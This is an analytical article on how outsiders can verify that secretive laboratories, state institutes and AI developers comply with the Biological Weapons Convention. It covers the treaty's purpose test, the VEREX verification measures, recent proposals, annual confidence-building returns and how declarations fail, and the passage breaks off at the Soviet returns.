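# Verifying dual-use biological research at organisations that disclose little

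## What has to be verified, and why biology makes it hard

Verifying dual-use biological research means checking, from outside, whether an organisation that works with dangerous biology does so for peaceful ends. Research is dual-use when its materials, methods or results can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, as is true of much microbiology. A laboratory might have a fermenter (a temperature-controlled tank for growing microbes), a freezer that holds a pathogen, and a dozen people who know how to handle both. The staff could use the tank to grow the pathogen for a vaccine against it or for a weapon, and for much of the process a visitor watching them would see no difference.

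The main international rule is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no body whose job is to find out whether members comply. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that some specialists on the treaty increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can produce a therapeutic or a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which is being made. But months of records, purchases, samples and interviews might provide much better evidence than one look at one tank.

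### The purpose test

Under Article I of the BWC, a state may hold biological agents and toxins only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, which analysts call the general purpose criterion, takes the place of a fixed list of forbidden agents. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains that the rule reaches well beyond anything that looks like a weapon and covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

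That breadth has a price, which is that intent becomes part of the legal question. The same vial is lawful in one freezer and unlawful in another, depending on what its owner means to do with it, and nobody can take a sample of an intention. States do not even agree on the vocabulary. During a drafting session in August 2026 the diplomat in the chair resisted the phrase "peaceful purposes" on the ground that someone would have to define it: "Maybe what's peaceful for me is not peaceful for you," he said, according to an automatic United Nations (2026) transcript. (He lost. The phrase went in.)

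The words "types and quantities" give an outsider something firmer to work with. Nobody can observe purpose, but an outsider can work out what should be true if the stated purpose were the real one, and then check. Suppose an institute says it is developing a vaccine for its own country's soldiers. That project would involve a rough number of doses, a plausible choice of organisms, some animal trials and perhaps a regulator's file. If the institute holds far more material than the project could use, or material of a kind the project doesn't need, it should explain why.

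### Capability, activity and purpose

Someone who asks what a laboratory "is doing" may be asking about its capability, its activity or its purpose, and the evidence for each is different. Capability is what the organisation could do with its present people, equipment and stocks. Activity is what it does or has done, and purpose is the reason for that activity.

An inspector at an animal-vaccine plant with a large fermenter can assess the plant's capability fairly easily, by reading the tank's volume off a plate and seeing whether the building could contain a dangerous organism. To learn about the plant's activity, the inspector needs production records, cleaning logs, samples and the accounts of people who worked there, all of which may be incomplete. Finally, the inspector can only infer the work's purpose from evidence such as who ordered it, who paid for it, whether it produced a vaccine,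 and whether anyone vaccinated an animal with that vaccine.

Inspectors can go wrong by using evidence about one question to answer another. Nearly every competent microbiology laboratory has some worrying capability, so an inspector who treats capability as proof of guilt will repeatedly raise false alarms, reporting violations where there are none. The opposite mistake is to treat a tidy record of activity as proof of innocence, because a project to defend against a pathogen may involve the same experiments as the opening stage of a project to use it as a weapon.

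Some checks need to establish only activity, not purpose. One example is a national regulator checking whether a company kept its pathogen collection within the terms of its licence. Checking compliance with the BWC is harder because whether work is lawful depends on its purpose.

### Why the nuclear and chemical systems do not transfer

Inspectors already verify compliance with treaties covering dual-use nuclear and chemical goods. Uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why biology is hard to verify.

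Uranium is scarce, instruments can measure it, and it doesn't reproduce as organisms do. An inspector can therefore draw up a material balance, which compares what a site acquired with what it used, destroyed and still holds. A gap in the balance can indicate that material has been diverted. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison for biology because, like the Biological Weapons Convention, it defines weapons by intent. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points out that the chemical convention's members made this definition workable by adding lists of chemicals and threshold quantities.

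Revill, who runs the weapons-of-mass-destruction programme at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), thinks BWC members might agree on a list of agents, and that a list could help focus declarations and routine inspections. But it would take a long time to negotiate and would always be missing new agents. Quantity thresholds look worse than a list. He cites a 1999 negotiating paper which noted that microorganisms replicate, so a stock below the limit could pass it within hours. Ten doublings multiply a stock roughly a thousandfold. Even a truthful declaration of a small quantity is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory could have a week later.

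Verification is also hard because there are so many places to inspect. Fermenters, centrifuges and freezers are ordinary equipment in universities, hospitals and drug companies. Revill counts some 17,000 institutions that published papers in biology, broadly understood, in 2022 alone, and more than 15,000 applicants for biotechnology patents. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each of the 17,000 institutions once would take about seventy years. Most of them do nothing relevant to weapons, which makes the task smaller than this figure suggests, but the count also leaves out laboratories that publish nothing.

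Revill's figures for effort and money show how far apart the three systems stand:

| System | On-site checks | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (IAEA) | 2,975 verification missions in 2022 | over $166 million for verification in 2022 |
| Chemical (OPCW) | 241 facility inspections a year before the pandemic | over $32 million for verification and inspections in 2022 |
| Biological (BWC) | none | $2.1 million in 2023 for everything, chiefly meetings and a support unit of four people |

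States draw different lessons from this. Russia and China, among others, have supported some form of routine inspection of industry, while the United States has doubted the value of routine inspections in biology, partly because of the number of sites. Revill concludes that no affordable and politically acceptable system could guarantee detection of any form of biological weapon, but that several measures in combination could raise confidence considerably. That seems the right standard, and it is much lower than "true verification" implies. It leaves open how much confidence is enough. When BWC members debated the matter in August 2025, they generally accepted that no system is perfect, but according to CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025), nobody asked aloud how close to perfect a system must be.

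### Who keeps secrets, and why

Many honest organisations disclose little. A defence laboratory that tests masks, detectors and vaccines learns where they fail, and publishing those failures would help an attacker. A state disease institute has patient records, unpublished results and a pathogen collection whose exact location it would rather not disclose. A private firm depends on keeping its manufacturing know-how and the names of its customers confidential. Parts of the pharmaceutical industry opposed the last attempt at a BWC verification protocol, which collapsed in 2001, and Revill attributes their opposition to fear of an intrusive system.

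An AI developer here means a company that trains models that can answer questions about biology or help design biological molecules. Such a company guards its trained models against theft. It also withholds details of its biology safeguards (the filters, access rules and monitoring that limit dangerous biological help), because a full description would show people how to get around them.

All of these reasons for secrecy can also be used to hide something. A government can classify an offensive project just as it would a detector trial. An institute can describe an unlicensed experiment as work awaiting publication, and a firm can plead commercial confidence to conceal what a customer ordered. An AI developer can cite security to avoid the embarrassment of revealing that a safeguard failed its test or that it kept to a launch date it should have postponed. Secrecy on its own is therefore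 weak evidence of wrongdoing. It is more informative to see whether an organisation that refuses to show one thing will offer another way to answer the question.

Unlike the other organisations, an AI developer need not own any biological equipment or materials. On an ordinary reading, a model is not an agent, a toxin or a means of delivery, so the purpose test is hard to apply to it, if it applies at all. An outsider would mostly want to know what help the model can give to someone who has a laboratory, and whether its safeguards work. The chair of the August 2026 talks nevertheless raised AI when opening them, pointing to reports that researchers had used it to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

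### By what right an outsider asks

The strongest authority is a UN Security Council order, which can require a state to admit inspectors, as one did with Iraq in 1991. It is also the rarest, because any of the five permanent members can veto it.

A treaty can do the same job more routinely, since a state that joins accepts inspectors in advance. Members of the nuclear and chemical treaties give this consent, but members of the BWC do not. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes three layers of compliance under the convention, one legally binding, one politically binding and one wholly voluntary, and a fourth, verification, which it calls "elusive". Members submit annual information returns, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs), but nobody formally checks them. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged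 use of biological weapons, but it starts from a suspected attack, so it is little help when the concern is a laboratory's research.

Domestic law applies directly to private firms and institutes. A licensing authority can enter premises, demand records and withdraw permission to work. But it has no powers abroad, and a government running a secret programme is unlikely to have its own regulator investigate it.

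An outsider can gain access through a contract. A funder may make access to a laboratory's records a condition of a grant, and an AI developer may hire an evaluator to test its safeguards. The contract determines what the outsider sees, how long the work lasts and who may publish the result, and the organisation under examination has usually helped to draft it. An invitation is a weaker basis for verification than a contract because the host chooses the day of the visit and which rooms to show.

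An inspection is an examination under a legal right of entry, whereas the host may refuse a visit. In an audit, an outsider checks an organisation's claims against evidence, and may be working under contract, law or invitation. If the host refuses access, an inspector can report the refusal itself as a breach, but a visitor learns almost nothing and can report only that the host declined, as it was free to do.

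### Where the treaty talks stand

BWC members have been trying since 2023 to agree on how to fill the gap. Their Ninth Review Conference, in late 2022, set up a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block it.

Progress has come late. The group's December 2025 session closed without a final report (CBW Events, 2025), and the members added a session in February 2026, at which the chair put agreement at 70 per cent of the draft (United Nations, 2026). At the end of the August 2026 session, he announced that delegations had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal consultations (United Nations transcript of the closing meeting).

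That number overstates progress because it measures only how much text delegations have accepted, not how hard the rest is. The rest includes disputes that have lasted for decades, among them sanctions and export controls. The acceptances are also provisional. If the whole report fails, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it approved. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in his farewell speech in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

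The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 (United Nations, *Session Program*, 2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted on 1 September that this leaves five negotiating days. Delegations can consult informally before then, but the group cannot adopt anything until that session. The Tenth Review Conference, which would act on the report, is due in 2027.

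Even complete success in December would not produce a verification system. It would produce a recommendation to set up another group. Nearly everyone accepts that the 2027 conference should create an open-ended working group on compliance and verification, "open-ended" meaning that any member may take part. The fullest account of its job is in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a chair's text of October 2025 that delegations have since cut and revised. Under that draft the new group would consider:

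- on-site and off-site methods of verification
- mandatory declarations
- rapid investigation of alleged violations, balanced against national security and proprietary secrets
- a possible permanent organisation to run the system

It would meet for a proposed 20 days a year, at an estimated cost of about $600,000. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

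Delegations disagree most sharply over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" in the draft mandate, which members chose in 2022 to avoid prejudging the outcome. In February 2026 some delegations objected that "possible" concedes too much, because an effective verification system has to be binding. Others replied that a binding core could be supplemented by voluntary measures. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase from the opposite position. As the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes, Iran has long held that only a legally binding agreement is sufficient, and China and Russia also favour the traditional treaty route.

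For a laboratory that discloses little, the advocates of binding rules have the stronger argument, because a state with something to hide can decline to take part in voluntary measures. But a legal right of entry would not help an inspector interpret what is in the tank, so American doubts about routine inspection have some force.

Members also disagree about which obligations to verify. The United States proposed in February that the new group cover only Articles I and II, which contain the ban itself and the duty to destroy or convert existing weapons. Many delegations resisted, some because they want it to cover Article X, on peaceful cooperation, too. According to a United Nations transcript, a Dutch diplomat partly resolved the dispute in August by using language from Article I, including its reference to equipment and means of delivery, to describe what the group would discuss. Delegations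 accepted almost all of the sub-paragraphs on that subject.

In September 2025, outside the BWC negotiations, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system for the convention. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* observed that neither the White House nor the State Department had released a document explaining the plan. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that software could help members collect and compare the information they already share, but cannot create a verification regime to which they have not agreed. Software also would not give anyone access to laboratories.

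## Choosing the claims to test and the measures to test them

An inspector cannot test the statement "our work is peaceful", because almost any observation would fit it, even a freezer full of pathogens. The inspector therefore has to replace the statement with specific claims that evidence could contradict, such as claims about which agents the organisation holds, how much of each it has, how they are contained, who funds and directs the work, and what the organisation does not publish and why.

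The claims also have to be relevant to a legal obligation. UNIDIR (2023) advises building verification around explicit obligations under the BWC, which for a research laboratory means mainly the purpose test in Article I. A claim that has no bearing on that test, such as that an institute pays its technicians on time, is not worth including even if it is easy to check. UNIDIR also warns that the evidence will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so governments will have to make a political judgement. Well-chosen claims leave them less to argue about when they do.

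### A closed institute that says it makes vaccines

In an invented example, a state-owned institute with eighty staff on a fenced site publishes one or two papers a year and tells an inspector that it does only vaccine research. When the inspector presses for detail, the director names four pathogens, a sponsor and a few reasons for secrecy. The inspector records the answers as six claims. Each claim also needs to state the dates and buildings it covers, because "we hold four agents" could otherwise refer only to one room on the morning of the visit.

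| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Innocent explanation for the bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute holds only the four agents on its list | Freezer inventory matches the list, and samples from benches and drains show nothing else of concern | Genetic traces of a dangerous organism missing from the list | Residue of an old project, or a clinical sample that nobody had yet identified |
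| It holds no more than vaccine research needs | Purchases of growth medium (the nutrients that microbes feed on) fit the experiments in the notebooks | Purchases far above what those experiments would use | A bulk discount, spoiled batches, or an order shared with another institute |
| Its containment suits the four agents | Building plans, maintenance logs and energy use fit the stated safety level | Much stricter containment than any listed agent requires | A building designed for a project that later lost its funding |
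| The health ministry pays for everything | Grant letters and bank records agree with the accounts | Payments from a military office that the director did not mention | The army wants a vaccine for its soldiers |
| The scientific director chooses the projects | Minutes, approvals and staff interviews agree | Staff describe a project that the director never approved | A side project that began informally, or an out-of-date chart of who reports to whom |
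| It withholds only patient data and results awaiting a patent | Patents or papers appear after a delay | Whole projects leave no patent, paper or patient record | The experiments failed, and nobody wrote them up |

The inspector also has to check the innocent explanations in the last column, because each is itself a claim. If the institute bought extra growth medium to get a discount, there should be an invoice showing the discount and a surplus in the storeroom. The inspector can drop the matter if both exist, but if neither does, the explanation has failed and the original bad sign counts for more.

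Evidence in favour of a claim is often weaker than it looks. A freezer inventory that matches the institute's list is weak evidence, because it would also match if the institute were working on the same four pathogens for a weapon. Evidence is more useful the more its likelihood depends on whether the institute is lying, and analysts can put numbers on that difference. Ten years of supposed vaccine work without one animal trial or one letter to a regulator is much stronger evidence, because such a gap would be unlikely if the institute were telling the truth.

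The main reason to test six modest claims rather than one ambitious one is that the claims constrain one another. The list of agents determines what containment the institute needs, and the containment largely determines what the building costs to run. An institute that gave a false list might therefore also have to falsify its maintenance logs and accounts, which different people keep.

The claim that deserves the most effort depends on what the inspector is worried about. Quantity comes first if the worry is a stockpile, but it matters less than computer records and orders for synthetic DNA if the worry is early design work, some of which now happens on computers. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) call a set of feared scenarios a threat model, and defining one is the first of their six recommendations to BWC members.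 They expect agreement to be hard because many governments classify their threat models, and some experts fear that a published description of a modern weapons programme would help someone build or hide one.

### The 21 measures that VEREX assessed

The most thorough official study of how to test such claims is more than thirty years old. In September 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, BWC members set up a group of government experts, usually known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador, chaired its four sessions in 1992 and 1993. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) sorts the measures by whether the inspector has to enter the facility:

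| Where | Group | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site (12) | Information monitoring | publications; legislation; data on trade and production; voluntary information sharing between states; exchange visits by scientists |
| | Declarations | regular mandatory reports, including notice of new events |
| | Remote sensing | satellites; aircraft; ground-based sensors |
| | Inspection from outside the boundary | sampling; observation; auditing of records |
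| On-site (9) | Exchange visits | visits under international arrangements |
| | Inspection | interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing of records; sampling; medical examination of staff |
| | Continuous monitoring | by instruments; by resident personnel |

The experts judged each measure by six criteria, which their mandate had laid down:

1. how much information it provides, how good that information is, and what it misses
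2. whether it can tell prohibited activity from permitted activity
3. whether it can resolve doubts about compliance
4. what technology, materials, staff and equipment it needs
5. what it implies for money, law, safety and organisation
6. how far it would disturb legitimate research and industry, or expose commercial secrets

The first three criteria concern how well a measure works, and the other three concern the burden it places on everybody. A measure can do well on one set and badly on the other. Surveillance of publications is cheap and hardly intrusive, but incomplete, because scientists don't publish everything. Satellites can survey large areas, but the experts rated their chance of detecting a violation as low, since microbiology has few features that are visible from outside. They were even more pessimistic about samples taken outside the site, where they thought the risk of both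 false positives and false negatives might be very high.

Those two kinds of error correspond to two terms in the group's methodology that are also used in medical testing. Sensitivity, or detection probability, is the chance that a measure detects a violation that exists. Specificity is the chance that it detects nothing when there is nothing to detect, so a measure with low specificity produces many false alarms. An inspector needs to know both, because a measure that always reports a violation is useless despite its perfect sensitivity.

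The experts concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, and then studied combinations of measures. Twenty-one measures can form 210 pairs, and more than two million combinations of any size, so they worked through five examples. One combined declarations, information sharing between states, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. Another used only on-site measures: interviews, visual inspection, checks on key equipment, audits and sampling. Declarations were the measure the experts most often wanted to pair with another.

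Verification measures can be tested together for synergy, meaning a combined result better than the sum of the parts. In an invented example, an institute's declaration shows only how much growth medium it claims to need, and a supplier's sales figures show only how much it bought. Comparing the two may reveal a surplus, and the inspector then knows which storeroom to visit and which technician to interview. Without the comparison, the inspector would make the same visit without knowing what to look for.

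The experts broadly found that measures work better in combination, with some qualifications. They wrote that some combinations could sharpen the distinction between permitted and prohibited activity, but that some weaknesses of individual measures would survive any combination, and that in some cases combining measures could make the limitations worse. That can happen because every extra check costs money, exposes another secret and may raise another false alarm. Two measures can also share an error. If a newspaper and a foreign government both relied on the same mistaken defector, the inspector would be counting one source as two.

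The group also had some early evidence on intrusiveness. Canada and the Netherlands had run a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had run one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three told the group that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. These results are encouraging, but the governments were friendly, the firms co-operated and nobody was trying to hide anything.

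VEREX had no mandate to design a verification system or to weigh the politics. A working paper of the 1994 BWC Special Conference noted that the conference was the first chance to weigh the politics. The conference led to the protocol negotiations that failed in 2001. According to Feakes (2023), in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, the chair's compromise text rested on declarations, visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations. VEREX had studied much the same kind of combination. The United States rejected the text as ineffective and, according to Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, also worried about exposing secrets of its own biodefence work.

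The central technical finding has held up better than the protocol. CBW Events reported that delegates at the 2024 treaty talks broadly acknowledged that no single technique would be enough and that they would need a mix. Revill and colleagues want a second VEREX to examine the tools that have appeared since the first, but add that even the best tools will be of little use unless states agree on how to invoke them.

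### What the newer proposals add

The compendium by Stiefel and colleagues, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is the nearest thing to an unofficial second VEREX. It draws on a 2024 workshop of more than thirty experts in Amsterdam and covers methods of collecting data, procedures for using them, and institutions to run the procedures. Stiefel and colleagues aim for "enhanced transparency", their term for something between today's unchecked annual returns and full verification.

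They mainly add new kinds of evidence for an inspector to use. In 1993 the experts complained that tests did not exist for some agents. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can now detect an organism that nobody thought to look for. Outside companies, such as the firm that synthesises a laboratory's DNA or the AI developer whose model it uses, may also hold records of the laboratory's work. Those records could be very informative about the first and last claims in the table, but the authors admit that getting the companies to share them is a large obstacle.

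Another proposal is for analysts to establish what ordinary research looks like in purchases, staffing, publications and samples, perhaps with machine learning, and then look for departures from that baseline. Under this proposal, an anomaly would justify a closer look but would not prove that a weapons programme exists. For secretive organisations, the baseline has to come from other closed laboratories, about which there is much less data, because one drawn from open universities would make nearly every defence laboratory look odd, including the honest ones.

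Stiefel and colleagues suggest inferring intent from a sustained mismatch between what an organisation says it is doing and what it is seen to do. The table above uses the same logic. Unlike VEREX, they don't grade every option against common criteria, so their readers get a longer list of options with less guidance on which to choose.

In 2025 Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, proposed a way to score individual facilities. It has four indicators:

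- technical risk, such as high-risk agents held without justification or in poor containment
- executive oversight, including a biosafety committee and supervision by senior scientists
- negligence, such as missing safety plans, risk assessments or staff vetting
- transparency, judged by whether the facility hides protocols, describes its aims vaguely or refuses audits and peer review

An assessor places the facility in one of four tiers on each indicator and can average the results. Tier 1 means strong oversight and openness. Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and could justify a formal investigation. The tiers are useful diplomatically as well as technically. Governments might tolerate the assessment because a Tier 3 rating does not formally accuse them of making weapons.

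Averaging the four indicators is a mistake because it can hide a serious technical risk. Suppose one laboratory is open, well supervised and carefully documented, but holds a dangerous agent that it cannot justify. It scores 4 for technical risk and 1 on each of the other indicators, an average of 1.75. A second laboratory holds nothing worrying but is disorganised and secretive. It scores 1 for technical risk and 3 on each of the others, an average of 2.5. The second laboratory gets the worse average, although the first laboratory's unexplained agent bears much more directly on Article I. An inspector who uses the four indicators should report them separately.

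*Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a framework published by the International Science Council, assesses whole states. It would replace lists of pathogens with indicators that something is becoming a weapon, including unusual outbreaks, odd purchases and a sudden expansion of medical countermeasures. It would rank verification measures by how much each deters and costs, and grade states on a scale from full to incomplete compliance. A poor country with weak safeguards would get help, and its low grade would not be an accusation.

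The cost ranking is a useful addition for an inspector with a small budget. The criticism that many of the 21 VEREX measures are redundant is less convincing. One example given is interviewing, monitoring and examining laboratory staff, but a blood test may reveal an exposure that a technician is unwilling to mention in an interview. Having two ways to check the same fact helps when the host might be lying.

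### Bad management and hostile purpose

The serious objection to indicators of this sort is that they measure how well a laboratory is run, while compliance with the treaty depends on what the laboratory is for. Missing records, weak supervision and secrecy are also common in laboratories with no hostile purpose. Bijl and colleagues assume that missing safeguards can imply intent, but they concede that treating safety and security together can blur the line between unintentional failures and deliberate violations. VEREX had already noted that standards of record-keeping vary, and that a country's lack of relevant laws is no sign of a violation.

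The objection is stronger for a competent weapons programme. Its managers would want good containment to avoid infecting their own staff, and they would probably vet employees and keep notes carefully. Such a laboratory could do well on oversight and negligence while an underfunded public-health laboratory did badly. On those two indicators, the public-health laboratory might even look more like a weapons programme than the real one.

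Zakaria and Naik avoid part of the problem by saying that their scales cannot establish non-compliance. They require an investigation for that, and it would end in one of four findings: accidental neglect, wilful neglect, malicious intent or unknown intent. Including "unknown" is sensible because an investigator without that option would have to guess. But they also say that only the investigation of an outbreak can demonstrate non-compliance. This misreads the treaty, which forbids developing and stockpiling biological weapons whether or not anything has escaped.

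So the objection succeeds against using poor management as a measure of intent, but management still matters. If the invented institute has lost its purchase records, the inspector cannot test the claim about quantity and should record it as untested, rather than record it as false or let it pass. Dangerous negligence may deserve action in its own right, as Bijl and colleagues argue, but that action is the responsibility of a safety regulator and requires no finding about weapons.

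An inspector can learn more about purpose from bad records when they are confined to particular places or periods. If the institute's notebooks are badly kept in every building and every year, the most likely explanation is general carelessness. If they are immaculate except in one corridor over eight months, the director needs to explain the exception. Because this compares parts of the same institute, it doesn't penalise a poor laboratory for failing to meet a rich country's standards. The explanation may still be innocent, such as a flood or an archivist's departure. The inspector can check by asking for the repair bill or the departure date, and by finding out what the corridor's occupants ordered during those eight months.

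## Reading declarations and finding what they leave out

An institute or its government has usually described the institute's work in a document before anyone compares its orders with its notebooks. Under the BWC, this document is the annual confidence-building return. Reading it takes little effort and doesn't require a site visit. Most returns are dull and some have been false, but an analyst who knows what the forms cover can work out what is missing from one.

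### What the annual returns cover

BWC members agreed to exchange returns in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", a phrase that UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) repeats for the officials who fill them in. (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office.) Members enlarged the set of forms in 1991 and have changed it only slightly since. Six forms remain, behind a cover sheet:

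| Form | What a state reports | What can stay out |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories with the highest containment; the national biodefence programme and its main facilities | Facilities that give biodefence only a small share of their resources |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Outbreaks that the government regards as ordinary |
| C | Policy on publishing research | The unpublished research itself |
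| E | Laws, regulations and export controls | Whether anyone enforces them |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Whatever the state prefers not to confess |
| G | Factories that make licensed vaccines for people | Animal-vaccine plants and unlicensed products |

An animal-vaccine plant with a large fermenter might be missing from even a complete and honest return. Form A is the most useful form for an analyst because it covers each main biodefence facility's staff numbers, funding, floor area and publications, all of which other people also record.

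Returns are due each 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. CBW Events (2025) counted 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, said another 102 had arrived by mid-August 2025, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The convention has about 190 members, so roughly four in ten sent nothing even in the record year. But the number of states that had never submitted a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025.

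Far fewer returns are open to the public. States choose whether to publish, and only 35 per cent of those submitting in 2025 had made theirs public when Feakes spoke. That is about 36 returns, from fewer than one in five member states. Other governments can read the rest with a password, but journalists and academics cannot.

Nobody formally checks the returns. Feakes reminded members that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were never designed to assess compliance. (He meant "declaration" in the strict treaty sense; a return is a declaration in the ordinary sense, since it is a state's own account of its facilities.) His unit receives and distributes the returns, compiles statistics and helps states that ask. It has no mandate to ask a state whether its return is true. Giving it one would start the verification system that members have failed to agree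 on since the 1990s.

Governments could check one another's returns without any new mandate, but few seem to. At a 2024 workshop, the unit polled about sixty officials who handle BWC matters in their own countries. Only 7 per cent, or about four people, said they regularly looked at other states' returns, while 30 per cent hardly ever looked and 29 per cent never did. The poll may understate readership, because intelligence analysts don't usually attend such workshops. Still, *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists a lack of analysis among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

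In the same poll, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the returns collectively. Changing the forms has proved harder. CBW Events reported that at the August 2026 talks Russia was still pressing members to consider proposals it had already made, including one on military laboratories overseas.

### Which facilities the protocol would have caught

The protocol that collapsed in 2001 would have made declarations compulsory. Its drafters used triggers, which are conditions that oblige a state to declare a facility. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1999) shows the proposals part-way through the negotiation, with square brackets around almost everything in dispute. The facilities covered included biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and maximum-containment laboratories. States would also have had to describe past weapons programmes, though they had not agreed whether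 "past" began in 1925, 1946 or 1975.

Several triggers needed a numerical threshold. One proposal for biodefence set it at five person-years, equivalent to five people working full time for a year or ten working half time. For vaccine plants, one bracketed figure was 100 litres of total fermenter capacity. Another would have covered any plant that made more than 5,000 doses of a single human vaccine, licensed or not.

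Every such number creates a gap beneath it. A laboratory with five people working on detectors would report, and its neighbour with four would not, although nothing about the fifth person makes the work more dangerous. The drafters knew this, and different proposals tried to narrow it in different ways:

- a facility below five person-years would still report if it met any other trigger
- a facility would report if it did more than 10 per cent of its country's biodefence work, whatever its size
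- a facility with more than two person-years would appear on a list, with general information only
- a country with too few facilities above the line would declare its largest ones anyway

The 10 per cent rule works well for a small country but is least useful for large programmes, which have the most laboratories to overlook. Suppose a government spends 20 person-years on biodefence, spread over six laboratories with three or four each. None reaches five, but each does at least 15 per cent of the national total, so all six would report. In a country with 1,000 person-years, a laboratory of four people does 0.4 per cent of the work. It would appear on the shorter list at most, and a laboratory of two would not appear at all.

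In a less prominent dispute, some proposals applied the threshold to a "facility", defined as the room, laboratory or structure where the work happens, while another applied it to the total effort across a site under one management. Two adjoining laboratories with three person-years each would fall below a threshold of five if counted separately and above it if counted together. Counting by site seems clearly better, because an organisation can draw the boundaries between its rooms wherever it likes.

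Under the protocol, a state could have marked the names of particular facilities and agents as confidential, and only the protocol's technical staff would have seen them. This would have suited organisations with real secrets. The confidence-building system has no equivalent. Even a restricted return goes to every member government, so a state that wants to keep a sensitive detail from its rivals has to leave it out.

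Lower thresholds would have covered more facilities, but they would also have brought in hospitals and university departments and created more forms to review. Any threshold would still leave some facilities out. When a facility is missing from a declaration, an analyst should check whether the rules covered it before asking why it is missing.

### Four ways a declaration can fail

A declaration can contain a false statement, leave something out, include true information that reveals nothing about purpose, or contain an honest mistake. Each problem needs a different check, and an analyst who confuses them may accuse the wrong people. The invented vaccine institute, with its eighty staff and four declared pathogens, can illustrate each one.

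Suppose a government reports that an institute closed its high-containment wing three years ago, but the wing is still running. A false statement like this is the easiest failure to expose because other records can contradict it, such as the electricity company's bills or invoices from the firm that services the air filters. The best records belong to people who had no reason to join in the lie and may not have known about it. Inspectors used suppliers' records this way against Iraq's false declarations in the 1990s.

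An omission is harder to find than a false statement, because there is no sentence to contradict. To notice that a return describes only three of an institute's four buildings, the analyst has to compile a separate list and compare the two. Sources for this list include author addresses on scientific papers, budget lines published by finance ministries, and institutes' job advertisements. A facility that appears in all of these but not in the return needs explaining. The analyst can also compare the return with earlier ones. If a facility appears for six years and then disappears, its closure should have left traces, such as redundancies, transferred staff or a sale of equipment. According to the United Nations transcript, 63 states submitted a return in each of the six reporting years to 2025, so this comparison is possible without gaps for about a third of the membership.

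Secretive organisations probably use true but uninformative statements most often, because these carry no risk. "The institute conducts research on the prevention of four infectious diseases" would be accurate for a vaccine project, and it could be accurate for a weapons project that also needed to protect its own staff. Comparing the statement with other sources will not show it to be false, so the analyst can only decline to count it as evidence of peaceful purpose and look at the figures around it. If the budget has tripled in four years while the description has stayed the same word for word, the analyst can ask where the extra money went.

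Honest errors are common, and Feakes's poll of officials suggests why. Of those who answered, 42 per cent had worked on their country's return for only one or two years, and only 18 per cent felt confident that they knew what to do. Many countries give the responsible official no legal power to demand information from other ministries, let alone from a defence laboratory, so the official may leave out a facility because the army didn't answer a request for information.

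Mistakes in a declaration, like those in an institute's notebooks, are harder to blame on carelessness when they all fall in one place, especially if correcting one creates another about the same building. One of the 1999 proposals would have given a state 90 days to declare information about a past programme that it found after filing. Such a rule is fair to the state and also useful to the analyst, because a government that passed up an easy chance to correct itself can less credibly claim that the error was accidental.

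### The Soviet returns and Russia's partial admission

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first round in 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes set up in the 1970s that officially developed vaccines and medicines. The Soviet declarations named real laboratories and presented their work as civilian or protective.

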